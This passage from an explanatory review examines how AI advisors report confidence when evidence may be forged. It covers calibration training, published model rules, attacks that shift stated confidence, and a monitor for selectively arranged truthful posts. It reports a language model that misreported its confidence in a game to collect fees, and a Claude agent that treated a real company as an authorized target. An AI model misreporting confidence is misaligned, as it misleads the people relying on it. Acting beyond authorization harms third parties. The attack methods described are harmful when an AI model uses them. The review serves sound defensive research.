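| When participants relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| When participants relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.72 | 4.52 |

Participants relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, and in those cases they trusted wrong answers almost as much as correct ones. They were better at telling the two apart when they had prior knowledge or the question was easy. On hard questions they trusted the wrong answers slightly more. This is worrying for the commander, who is asking an advisor because the question is hard and has little independent knowledge of the port.

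The experiment measured trust, and people might have been more cautious if they had needed to act on the answers. Three quarters of the answers were wrong, far more than most people would expect from an AI they use. Fan and colleagues discarded the explanations that another language model rated least trustworthy, so the remaining ones were probably more persuasive than a typical mistaken explanation.

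According to Fan and colleagues, the most persuasive explanations sounded like an expert, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. One of the three highest-scoring combinations included a statement of uncertainty, such as a remark that the AI was only 65% confident. The exact ranking is unreliable because each of the 126 possible combinations had an average of only about 49 ratings of wrong answers. Still, a modest hedge could plausibly make a false claim more convincing by making its author seem honest, and Kim and colleagues warned that bad actors might use hedges in this way. For example, a forger could have the operator at the port say that the launchers will "probably" be ready by tomorrow.

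Fan and colleagues assumed an attacker who can shape the AI's explanation directly, by tampering with its instructions, its training or the software that displays its output. An adversary who can plant only evidence may get a similar result if the advisor repeats the story in that evidence. Suppose the advisor writes:

> The missile unit has moved to the port and is preparing its launchers. Its crews are arranging parking with headquarters, which indicates that they intend to stay.

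Every claim here comes from one intercepted message, but the neutral tone makes them sound like the advisor's own findings. The forger supplied the story and the advisor added the expert manner. A hedge at the end would not undo this, because the commander would already have a coherent account of what the unit is doing and why. The advisor could instead attribute each claim to its source:

> In one intercepted message, someone at the port asks where to park launchers. The adversary may have written this message to mislead us. We have no independent evidence that the unit is at the port.

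The second version also leaves out the inference about the crews' intentions, which has no value as evidence if the message is a plant. If the message is genuine, though, attribution may lead the commander to give less weight to good evidence. Stating the 52% likelihood beside the attribution would limit that effect.

As a defence, Fan and colleagues propose software that checks each number and citation in an explanation and labels it as verified or unverifiable, but they did not test it. The software should catch citations a model has invented, but not false claims in a planted document.

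### What a hedge is worth after repeated use

A commander who consults an advisor every day will learn what its hedges usually mean. *Position* (Doula and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers should therefore treat stated uncertainty as a signal in a repeated game. The interface determines when the user sees a signal, the user accepts the AI's output or checks it, and the consequences shape what the user does next time. Ideally, users learn to accept output with one signal and check output with another. In a pilot study with 180 people, users of a system built on this principle checked more often and blindly accepted wrong outputs far less often. Because the system combined signals with consequences, the improvement may not be due to the signals alone.

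This view implies that constant hedging should stop carrying information. Suppose an advisor makes 100 reports, of which 20 are wrong, and the commander has time to check 25. The commander checks hedged reports first and chooses at random among reports that look alike:

| When the advisor hedges | Hedged reports | Share of hedged reports that are wrong | Errors the commander finds |
|---|---|---|---|
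| On 16 wrong and 9 correct reports | 25 | 64% | 16 |
| On 19 wrong and 61 correct reports | 80 | 24% | about 6 |
| Always | 100 | 20% | 5 |
| Never | 0 | – | 5 |

An advisor that hedges on every report is no more help in choosing what to check than one that never hedges. An advisor that hedges too widely can flag more of the wrong reports than a selective one, yet a commander who can check only some of the flagged reports will find far fewer errors, because most of them are correct. This would happen even without alarm fatigue.

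The arithmetic is sound, but the evidence that people notice the loss is weaker. Kim and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so the hedges carried no information about individual answers, yet participants responded to them throughout eight questions. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, trust in one answer hardly depended on whether the previous answer had been wrong. People seem to react to the words themselves until they learn how the advisor uses them, which requires finding out which reports were right. The commander may not find out for months, or ever. Constant hedging might then keep reducing the commander's confidence long after a better-informed reader would have learned to ignore it.

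Fan and colleagues report that participants' average trust fell from about 4.1 after they gave one low rating to nearly 2 after they gave ten in a row. They interpret this as gradual erosion after people repeatedly detect an attack. But they counted any rating from 1 to 3 as a detection, and generally distrustful people will produce more long runs of low ratings and then follow them with another low rating. The pattern could therefore appear even if nobody's trust had changed. A separate analysis that allowed for differences between participants showed a real but much smaller decline over the 40 questions.

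Hedging also changes when the advisor has something to gain. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a game in which an AI knows its chance of completing a task and reports high or low confidence. The user either pays the AI to try or does the task herself. The AI wants the fee, and the user does not know how honest or capable it is.

Arghal and colleagues prove that fully honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium. If the user expected honesty, she would blame bad luck for a failure after a high-confidence report. The AI could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. The researchers put a language model in the AI's position and told it which tasks it would probably fail. It claimed high confidence on 56% of those tasks. Its reporting destroyed 68% of the possible gains from delegation. Of that loss, 71% came from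 information missing from the reports, which even a user who understood the AI's strategy could not recover. Constant hedging removes information in the same way, by making good and bad cases look alike.

The game also gives an AI a reason to understate its confidence. The user learns how well the AI would have done only if she lets it try, so an AI that expects to fail can protect its reputation by getting itself rejected. Suspected deception gives an advisor a particularly good excuse, because if it calls a message a probable plant and the commander ignores it, nobody may ever learn whether the message was genuine. People have a similar incentive, since research that Ulmer and colleagues review found that those who hedge keep their credibility better when they turn out to be wrong. An organisation could reduce this incentive by making the advisor record a likelihood and a deception probability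 for every suspect message, then scoring both whenever the truth becomes known.

### Testing a warning that names deception

Kim and colleagues, Steyvers and colleagues, Holstein and colleagues and Fan and colleagues all tested how people respond to doubt or persuasion, but none of them had an AI explain its doubt by saying that someone might have tampered with its evidence. A direct test would keep the likelihood the same and vary only the reason. In the port example, participants could each see one of these reports:

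| Version | Report |
|---|---|
| Number only | "52% likely that the unit has moved." |
| Ordinary reason | "52% likely. This allows for the chance that we misheard the main recording." |
| Suspected deception | "52% likely. This allows for the chance that the adversary planted the main message." |
| Conditional report | "52% likely: 79% if the message is genuine and 30% if it is a plant. The chance of a plant is 56%." |

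Comparing the second and third versions would show whether naming a deceiver has an effect beyond giving any reason for doubt. Participants would choose whether to reroute, estimate the likelihood themselves and decide what to check first. An average estimate well below 52% in the third group but not the second would suggest that people were counting the suspicion twice. Their choice of check would show whether they understood that another intercept from the same channel would be nearly useless.

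The scenarios would need to include genuine messages that the advisor wrongly suspects as well as forgeries that it misses. Otherwise a wording that made people distrust everything could appear to work best. Each participant should also judge a later report from an unrelated source, to measure whether the suspicion carries over. Over a longer series of messages, the researchers could tell half of the participants which messages were genuine and give the others no feedback, to test how quickly people learn how reliable the warnings are.

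If each person made one decision, a study would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a rise in correct decisions from 50% to 60%. That is feasible with the public but not with senior officials; the Alan Turing Institute's exercise had only 16 of them. Having each person make several decisions would reduce the number needed, and a smaller follow-up with military officers could check whether they respond as the public does.

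## How models are trained and instructed to state their confidence

The advisor must give a number whichever wording serves readers best. How far the commander can rely on "52% likely" depends on how the model's developers trained or instructed it to produce such figures.

### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one along with its answer. Another way is to show the model its own answer in a later prompt and ask how likely it is to be right. A third is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

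Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, compared these methods on 100 trivia questions, one of which they later dropped because its answer is disputed. As in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the measure is how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one:

| Method | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
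| Confidence stated with the answer | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Confidence asked for afterwards | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Agreement with three further answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Asking the models how confident they were worked well, and checking whether their repeated answers agreed did much worse. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and in four of them all three further answers repeated the mistake. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight errors. The percentages are rough with so few errors, but it is clear enough that agreement fails because a model that has learned something false will probably repeat it each time. An advisor that reads the same forged intercept ten times could likewise reach the same wrong conclusion ten times. That agreement would reflect how convincing the message is and would not be evidence that the message is genuine.

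The wording of the question also affects the confidence a model states. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent ways, for example by asking how likely the answer was to be wrong and subtracting the reply from 100%. The figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold because of the wording alone. A three-point drop would put the commander's 52% below the break-even point. An organisation that buys an advisor should therefore choose one wording, keep to it, and measure calibration with it.

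### Why models learn to guess

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues observe in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that almost all successful training of this kind has scored only whether the answer is right.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "I don't know" always scores 0, so the model does better on average by guessing. Stated confidence doesn't affect the score, so the model also loses nothing by sounding certain.

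One way to measure how readily a model guesses is to take the questions it failed to answer correctly and count how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Suppose one model knows 80 answers out of 100 and guesses wrong on 60% of the rest. It gives 12 wrong answers, so 87% of the answers it offers are right. Another model knows only 50 and guesses wrong on 4% of the rest. It gives two wrong answers, so 96% of its answers are right, but it declines to answer 48 questions.

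A low guessing rate gives the commander some reassurance because it suggests that the advisor notices when it has no answer. That reassurance doesn't extend to a forged intercept, which gives the advisor a wrong answer instead of leaving it without one.

### A reward for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the probability it actually holds. The squared error behind the Brier score is one such rule. Let c be the model's stated confidence, let y be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. The penalty is (1−c)² with probability p and c² with probability 1−p, so on average it is

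$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The model's choice of c affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when c equals p. For an answer with a 52% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.25 if the model states 52% confidence and 0.39 if it states 90%. Stating 14%, which is too low by the same 38 points, also gives 0.39.

The penalty alone would be a bad thing to train on. A model could avoid it entirely by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a right answer, which makes the reward y − (c−y)². Its average value is

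$$p - (c-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The model still does best by reporting its honest confidence, which now gives an average score of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The 52% answer scores 0.27 on average, while a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

Not every proper scoring rule can be combined with correctness in this way. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. The 52% answer earns 0.52 − 0.69, or −0.17, on average, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for rules with a bounded penalty, if the point for a right answer is large enough.

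A model trained with this reward still has a reason to answer when it knows little, as long as it states its confidence honestly. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 on average if the model labels it 5%, but −0.72 if the model labels it 90%. The reward therefore suits an advisor whose reader wants a likelihood even when the evidence is poor.

### Results inside and outside the training task

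Damani and colleagues tested the reward on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of the necessary ones from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would sometimes lack the evidence it needed. They then tested it on the same task and on six others, including trivia, mathematics and science:

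| Training | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, other tasks | Accuracy, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 39.7% | 40% | 53.3% |
| Correctness only | 37% | 63.0% | 46% | 53.9% |
| Correctness and calibration | 3% | 62.1% | 21% | 56.2% |

On the training task, the new reward nearly eliminated calibration error but lowered accuracy by one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the error to 21%, which is still large, whereas rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers on these tasks that could not all be right.

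Prompting a model to think about its uncertainty helped much less than training it to do so. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 37% on the training task, which fell only to 34% when the researchers prompted it to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence.

Other studies confirm that these gains carry over unevenly. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training on trivia with only the squared penalty cut calibration error on trivia from 42% to 16% but left it at about 33% on school mathematics. The model did get better at giving its right mathematics answers more confidence than its wrong ones, but its confidence levels still didn't match how often it was right.

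In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained newer models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. For Qwen3-8B, calibration error on those subjects was 48% after training for correctness alone, 22% with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 17% with Lee and Lee's variant of it. On a model from another family, Damani and colleagues' reward lowered mathematics accuracy by seven points compared with correctness-only training, and the variant lowered it by three.

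Lee and Lee's variant has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is wrong, the model loses points for confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, it loses points for any gap between the two figures. With these extra penalties, honest confidence no longer maximises the reward. If both penalties have a weight of 1, an answer with probability p of being right scores best when the model states p/(1 + p(1−p)). For the commander's 52% that is about 42%, which would reverse the decision. Smaller weights produce a smaller bias, and lowering stated confidence may be useful on unfamiliar tasks, where models tend to be overconfident. The bias would still be a flaw in an advisor whose exact figure decides what the ships do.

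In all these studies, the unfamiliar questions were ones that no adversary had chosen.

### Matching words to the model's own consistency

A model can also learn to hedge in words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model may give different answers to the same question, yet sound sure of each one.

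One method builds training examples from the model's own answers, so no one has to supply the correct ones. Researchers draw ten answers to each question and measure how often the other answers contradict each one. They convert the rate of agreement into a phrase, such as "possible" for 40% to 55% or "very likely" for 80% to 90%, and have another model work the phrase into the answer. They then train the original model to produce these hedged answers directly.

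A model scores 1 when its wording matches its consistency and 0.5 when the two are unrelated. OLMo 2 13B scored 0.52 under an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when the prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points across the three sets.

The trained model can produce odd sentences. When the researchers asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to be the director. Elsley was its best guess, and the wording correctly showed that the guess was weak.

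This training makes a model's wording match its own beliefs, which may be false. If, every time the advisor considers the question, a forged intercept convinces it that a unit has moved, the method would teach it to write "It is certain that the unit has moved." The commander can still take the wording as a true account of what the advisor concluded. Developers would also need to change the vocabulary for official use, because the method expresses a 52% likelihood as "possible", while the American directive requires "roughly even chance". Eikema and colleagues report that their method also works with other sets of phrases and with numbers.

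### What training for deception would require

An advisor can learn to allow for planted evidence only if its training includes some. Each example would need two labels: whether the claim was true, and whether someone had planted the evidence. Let y now be 1 if the unit has moved and z be 1 if the message is a plant. The advisor states a likelihood c and a deception probability e, and its reward is

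$$R = -(c-y)^2 - (e-z)^2$$

The advisor minimizes each penalty by reporting the corresponding figure honestly. The reward needs no extra point for correctness because the advisor forecasts a fixed question here and cannot choose an easier one.

The same approach can teach a conditional report. The trainer scores the "if genuine" figure only on examples with genuine messages, and the "if planted" figure only on examples with plants. In the earlier count of 1,000 nights, the message arrived on 538 of them. An advisor trained on those nights would earn the most by stating these figures:

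| Figure | Nights that count toward its score | Best value |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a move | All 538 | 52% |
| Deception probability | All 538 | 56% |
| Likelihood if the message is genuine | 238 | 79% |
| Likelihood if the message is a plant | 300 | 30% |

If the advisor were trained only on a label for the claim, it could still learn to give the 52% figure, but the training would not teach it why the figure was so low. The separate target trains it to make the judgement that the commander needs to hear about. Models sometimes give contradictory figures, so calculating the 52% from the other three would be safer than asking for it separately.

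The choice of training examples matters as much as the reward. If every planted message in training supported a false claim, the advisor would learn to assume that deceivers always lie, and an adversary could mislead it with true claims. The advisor would also learn to treat any oddity as a sign of forgery if every genuine message looked tidy, and it might then dismiss a real message from a careless operator.

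The advisor also learns how common deception is from the share of plants in its training cases. Suppose an adversary controls the channel in half of those cases, but the true rate is one in ten. On receiving the intercept, the advisor would put the chance of a plant at 75% when it should be 25%, and the chance of a move at 43% when it should be 67%. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the odds, but only if they can estimate the true rate reasonably well.

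Reliable training labels are also hard to get. Researchers who write the forgeries know which messages are false, but the advisor may then learn to recognise their style and miss a real adversary's forgeries. Real cases avoid that problem but seldom come with a certain answer, as the long dispute over Nosenko shows. Even trivia labels can be wrong. Meyer and colleagues found seven correct answers marked as wrong in the standard answer key.

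None of the three training methods described above meets these requirements. Damani and colleagues removed evidence but did not plant false evidence, so their model could learn to notice only that evidence was missing. Lee and Lee's model states two confidence figures, but the trainer scores both on whether the answer was right, with no separate label for the quality of the evidence or the reasoning. Eikema and colleagues' models answered from memory, without documents that anyone could have forged.

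Developers have done more to protect models from planted instructions, such as a line hidden in a web page that tells a model to send someone's files elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses to such instructions so that it could make its other models more robust. A similar model could forge evidence for training, which would help with the problem of a fixed style. But it would have to teach a different defence, because a model can refuse every instruction it finds in a document, while an advisor that believed nothing in documents would be useless.

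### What developers' written rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI released the latest version of its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

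How firmly a model must follow such a rule depends on the rule's rank. Expressing uncertainty was only a guideline in the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) describes guidelines as weak defaults that a user can override by implication. If expressing uncertainty is still a guideline, a company that tells its AI advisor to write short, decisive summaries could unintentionally remove the hedges.

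The Spec has long told models to distrust instructions from outside sources. The first version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, said that a model must treat any instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions". This rule is a good defence against hidden commands but not against false statements, because whoever forged the intercept wants the advisor to treat it as information.

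In April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) mentioned the danger that a third party might mislead the model, for example through instructions hidden in a website. Mowshowitz reports that the latest version gives third-party manipulation more prominence, as one of three main sources of risk alongside the model's own failures and harmful instructions from users or developers.

In Mowshowitz's account, the most relevant guidance on what to tell the user comes from passages about human control. A model should raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but should not privately decide what the user would want and act on that. An advisor that silently discarded the intercept and reported 30% would arguably violate this principle, since the commander would never learn that the message existed. Under the new Spec, models should also flag evidence of compromised oversight, but that rule is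 about people keeping control of AI, and extending it to a forged radio message would take some interpretation.

Anthropic published the current version of its constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules. The constitution tells Claude to have calibrated uncertainty and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Like the Spec, it also tells Claude to treat instructions in documents and tool outputs as information, not as commands.

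The constitution also says that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Claude should match its trust in a channel to how secure the channel is, and never assume that any channel is completely secure. In the port case, the advisor should therefore ask who else can write to the radio channel before it relies on the intercept. The constitution also asks Claude to volunteer information that the user would want, which presumably includes a suspicion that the main evidence was planted. It does not say how to put that suspicion into numbers.

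Models do not always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models, now old, against their developers' published rules. Anthropic's models did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on the constitution of the time, while GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report. A buyer who wants an advisor to report messages it suspects are planted should therefore test whether it does so, using forged and genuine messages of the kind it will receive.

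## What manipulated input does to a model's stated confidence

An adversary may want an advisor to doubt good evidence or trust bad evidence, and researchers have produced both effects in language models. In one set of experiments, small changes to a prompt lowered a model's stated confidence and often changed its answer. In another, models read only true statements and confidently drew conclusions the statements did not establish.

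### Lowering a model's confidence

*On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) mostly tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models are now old. In one attack, a program made small edits to a question, asked the model again and kept the edits that lowered its stated confidence. In a second attack, the program searched for a single string of words that lowered confidence on many questions, and added it to the model's standing instructions. Random words about uncertainty served as a comparison.

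| Change | Model | Average fall in confidence | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms in the question | Both | 5.8 points | 22% |
| Synonyms, swapped words and deletions in the question | Both | 7.6 points | 42% |
| Random words in the instructions | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 points | 45% |
| Optimized words in the instructions | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 points | 56% |
| Random words in the instructions | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 points | 6% |
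| Optimized words in the instructions | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 points | 7% |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 30%, comes from the worst case of the optimized words, which lowered Llama-3-8B's stated confidence by 29.5 points on one set of questions. An adversary who can only plant evidence could not use that attack, because it requires access to the model's instructions. Rewording the question had a much smaller effect on average. The attacks also changed answers, but random words changed 45% of Llama-3-8B's right answers, so most of that instability came from the model rather than the attack.

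GPT-4o's confidence fell by 5 to 7 points on average when the program edited its questions. To find the right edits, the program had to see the model's confidence after each attempt. An adversary who can see only whether the ships turn would learn much less from each try.

In the same experiments, confidence stayed high when it should have fallen. As Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions one by one, the models' answers changed more and more often, but their average confidence stayed within 15 points of its starting value even when most of the words were gone. On sentences that other researchers had altered to cause wrong answers, accuracy fell, but stated confidence dropped by 5% at most. A commander therefore can't treat steady confidence as a sign that nobody has tampered with the evidence.

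Common defences did not help much. Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it might remove the harmful words, but it also changed the stated confidence on at least a third of harmless prompts. A defence that makes random changes to the prompt altered confidence on more than 70% of them. Two filters for suspicious prompts missed most of the attacks. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence, and they expected those to have less room to raise it because the models' stated confidence was already high.

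Ordinary rewording of a prompt seems to change a model's stated confidence only slightly. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) scored the robustness of stated confidence, where a score near 1 means little change. The score was 0.99 when researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.91 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters scored lower.

Deliberate attacks remain effective against at least some newer systems. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) made tiny changes to images that left a model's answer the same but distorted confidence measures taken from inside the model. On two of four models, some of these measures were inverted, so that higher confidence went with wrong answers. Training the measures to resist the attack worked only by making them less informative. This is a problem for any defence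 that aims only at stable confidence, because a model that always reports 80% is stable but gives users no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

### True statements that suggest a false conclusion

An adversary can raise a model's confidence without lying. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,090 false or unverified rumours from Twitter about six events, including the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo and the Germanwings plane crash. For each rumour, AI agents selected true reports about the same event and arranged them into a series of posts that suggested the rumour without presenting it as established. A model checked the posts against the original reports, but it may have missed a few errors.

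Each of 14 models first read the posts without seeing the rumour, then gave its own interpretation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers then showed the model the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it. Each model did this five times per rumour. Twelve models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Haiku accepted them 42% of the time and Qwen2.5-3B 55%. In 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, the model reported a confidence of 0.8 or more and then accepted the rumour in at least half of its runs.

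That confidence refers to the model's earlier interpretation, so it does not directly measure how sure the model was of the rumour. The models also had to answer "true" or "false", which could have led some to accept rumours they would otherwise have called "probably" true. But the posts clearly had a large effect. In a separate test on 158 of the rumours, three small models called the rumours true at most 6% of the time without the posts and between 57% and 89% of the time with them.

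In one case, the rumour was that a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, was the first victim of the Charlie Hebdo attack. The posts described the start of the attack, then the officer's presence, then a hashtag in his name, and finally his death. One model inferred from this timeline that he had met the attackers early, and reported a confidence of 0.92. The model accepted the rumour in all five runs. But the posts didn't give the order in which people died. If ten people were killed and we knew nothing else, each would have a 10% chance of being the first victim. Even if being there at the start doubled Merabet's chance, it would be only 20%.

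The evidence is weaker still because the agents chose the posts. They could draw on 1,814 reports about this attack, probably enough to find a few suggesting each of several different first victims. If a deceiver could assemble an equally suggestive story whether or not the claim was true, the story's likelihood ratio is close to one.

Some other inferences were more reasonable. Posts about the Germanwings flight mentioned the loss of its radar signal and then a timestamp of 9:39, and a model concluded that the plane had disappeared from radar at 9:39. Many careful readers would have thought this likely. Hu and colleagues count any acceptance of a rumour as an error, so their results combine wild guesses with sensible inferences that the model should have described as probable.

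A model can make the same mistake when nobody has arranged the evidence. Hu and colleagues cite a cybersecurity exercise in which a Claude agent inferred that a real company was one of its authorized targets because the company's name resembled the fictional target's and its systems were accessible from the exercise network. Both observations were correct, but neither showed that the agent had permission.

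An adversary could leak three genuine items that would each pass a test for forgery: a photograph of launchers leaving their inland base for repairs, an order for extra fuel at the port, and a notice closing one of the port's quays. An advisor that reported one likelihood "if the evidence is genuine" and another "if it is not" would miss the deception, because only the selection is misleading. The advisor would also have to ask who chose these items and what that person left out.

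None of the 14 models is among today's leading ones. Acceptance fell from 92% with Claude 3 Haiku to 77% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 42% with Claude 4.5 Haiku, so newer models may be more resistant. Even 42% would be far too high for an advisor on military decisions.

### Asking more models

Asking several models may not catch such mistakes. Hu and colleagues took a majority vote of the five runs, and the vote still accepted between 60% and 75% of rumours, depending on the model family. They also had another model judge the posts using all five written analyses, and it accepted between 58% and 70%.

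The five analyses all relied on the same posts, so their agreement was weak evidence, like matching intercepts that could all have been written by one deceiver. The judge could check the reasoning against the posts, and it corrected some mistakes. For example, four of the five runs accepted the claim that the gunman in a 2014 shooting in Ottawa had converted to Islam, but the judge rejected it. The judge was a small model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, and a stronger one might have done better.

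Knowing which posts influenced a model most also helps, but only to a limited extent. Hu and colleagues showed six models each post alone, found the one that most raised belief in the rumour, and then removed it from the full set. This reversed the model's verdict in 15.5% of the misleading sets, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random.

An influential post is not necessarily misleading. The researchers also built artificial worlds in which they knew every fact, and wrote stories whose conclusions followed from the evidence. The influence of individual posts varied about as much in these stories as in the misleading ones, and for one model it varied more. An alarm based on this variation, set using short factual statements, would have flagged between 81% and 100% of the sound stories. An advisor can therefore use influence to tell the commander which item to check, but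 not to decide whether an adversary planted it.

### A monitor that separates support from assumption

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that checks whether the evidence establishes a claim, regardless of how persuasive it is. The monitor needs to know the claim in advance, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model labels each post according to whether it establishes the claim if accurate, only suggests it, counts against it or has no bearing on it.
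2. The monitor calculates how strongly the posts as a whole promote the claim.
3. It sets aside the posts that only suggest the claim, because they need an extra assumption, and checks whether any post that establishes the claim remains.
4. If the posts promote the claim strongly and none establishes it, the monitor sends a warning to the model that is about to judge the claim.

For n posts, of which D establish the claim, S suggest it and C count against it, the strength of promotion is

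$$\text{promotion} = \frac{D + S - C}{\lceil n/2 \rceil}$$

where the denominator is half the number of posts, rounded up, and the monitor limits the result to between 0 and 1. It sends a warning when promotion is at least 0.5 and D is zero. In the Merabet example, suppose that five of the seven posts suggest that he was the first victim and two have no bearing on it. Promotion is then 5/4, which the monitor caps at 1. No post establishes the claim, so the monitor sends the warning.

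The warning says that the posts are consistent with the claim but do not establish it, and tells the model to answer "uncertain" instead of "true" if it agrees. The posts do not change. In tests of four small models on 158 rumours and 80 true claims, accuracy rose by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the real names with fictional ones and generated new posts, the gain was 5.6 to 13.7 points.

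These gains are less impressive than they sound. An answer counted as correct if the model accepted a true claim, or if it rejected a rumour or answered "uncertain" to one. Because two thirds of the claims were rumours, a model that accepted nothing would score 158/238, or 66%. With the monitor, the models scored between 68% and 77% on the version with fictional names, and each did worse on the version with real names. The models could also answer "uncertain" only when they had the monitor, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the warning.

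The monitor's test is so strict that it may also flag many true claims. The researchers arranged posts around true claims in the same way, and the monitor found a post that directly established the claim in only 39% of those sets. The other 61% could all have triggered the warning, compared with 91% of the sets that promoted rumours. The likelihood ratio of a warning could therefore be as low as 0.91/0.61, or about 1.5. At that ratio, a warning would raise a 50% prior chance that a claim was a rumour to only 60%. The monitor was much better at telling arranged posts from ordinary ones in chronological order, and gave warnings on only 4% of the ordinary sets. But those sets were easy to dismiss because their posts barely promoted the claim.

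The monitor gives false warnings partly because it considers posts one at a time. If one post gives a plane's altitude at noon and another gives a much lower altitude two minutes later, only together do they show that the plane descended rapidly. Hu and colleagues suggest that a better version would list the premises behind a conclusion and check each step.

The monitor also treats the posts as accurate. If a forged message at the port stated outright that the launchers had arrived, the monitor would count it as direct support and raise no warning. The monitor can help with evidence that is true but selective. The advisor would still need a separate estimate of the probability of forgery.

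The experiment gave the warning to a model that had an explicit instruction to answer "uncertain", so it offers no evidence about how a commander would respond. People might ignore the warning or read too much into it.

### False statements beside correct records

An adversary can mislead a model by placing a false statement next to correct information. Li and colleagues tested this on their four fast decision models. Each test page contained correct records, a short calculation, and an outsider's comment that either gave a false answer or falsely reinterpreted the records. The models had a mean accuracy of 91% without a false comment, but on 81% of the tasks at least one of the two false comments led to the attacker's chosen answer.

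False answers succeeded more often on hard calculations, which the models struggled to do themselves. False interpretations were most effective on easy calculations, where a model could calculate correctly from the wrong figures.

In this experiment, a commander who acted only when the advisor was at least 80% confident would still have accepted most of the wrong answers in six of the eight combinations of model and falsehood. Raising the threshold could even increase the share of accepted answers that were wrong, because under attack the errors were often the answers in which the model was most confident.

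Telling the models to weigh outside claims cautiously against the records made false answers less effective, but it made false interpretations more effective in three of the four models. Apparently the models considered the false interpretations more carefully and then used them.

A little reasoning helped far more. Li and colleagues compared OpenAI's fast decision model with a version of GPT-6 that was built on the same base model but could reason briefly before answering. On 48 matched tasks with false comments, accuracy was 39% without reasoning and 96% with it. Reasoning increased the average response time from 0.3 to 1.9 seconds, a delay that would hardly matter to the commander.

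In Hu and colleagues' experiment, asking two small models to reason step by step raised their acceptance of the rumours by 3 and 7 percentage points. The newer model in the other study may simply be better at reasoning, but the tasks differ too. Li and colleagues' pages included correct records, so a model that reasoned further could redo the calculation and find that the comment was wrong. The Twitter posts contained no such records, so more reasoning could only elaborate on the story they suggested. The port case is closer to the Twitter task, since the advisor has little besides the intercept and a cloudy photograph. More reasoning would help it more if it also had the drone's report.

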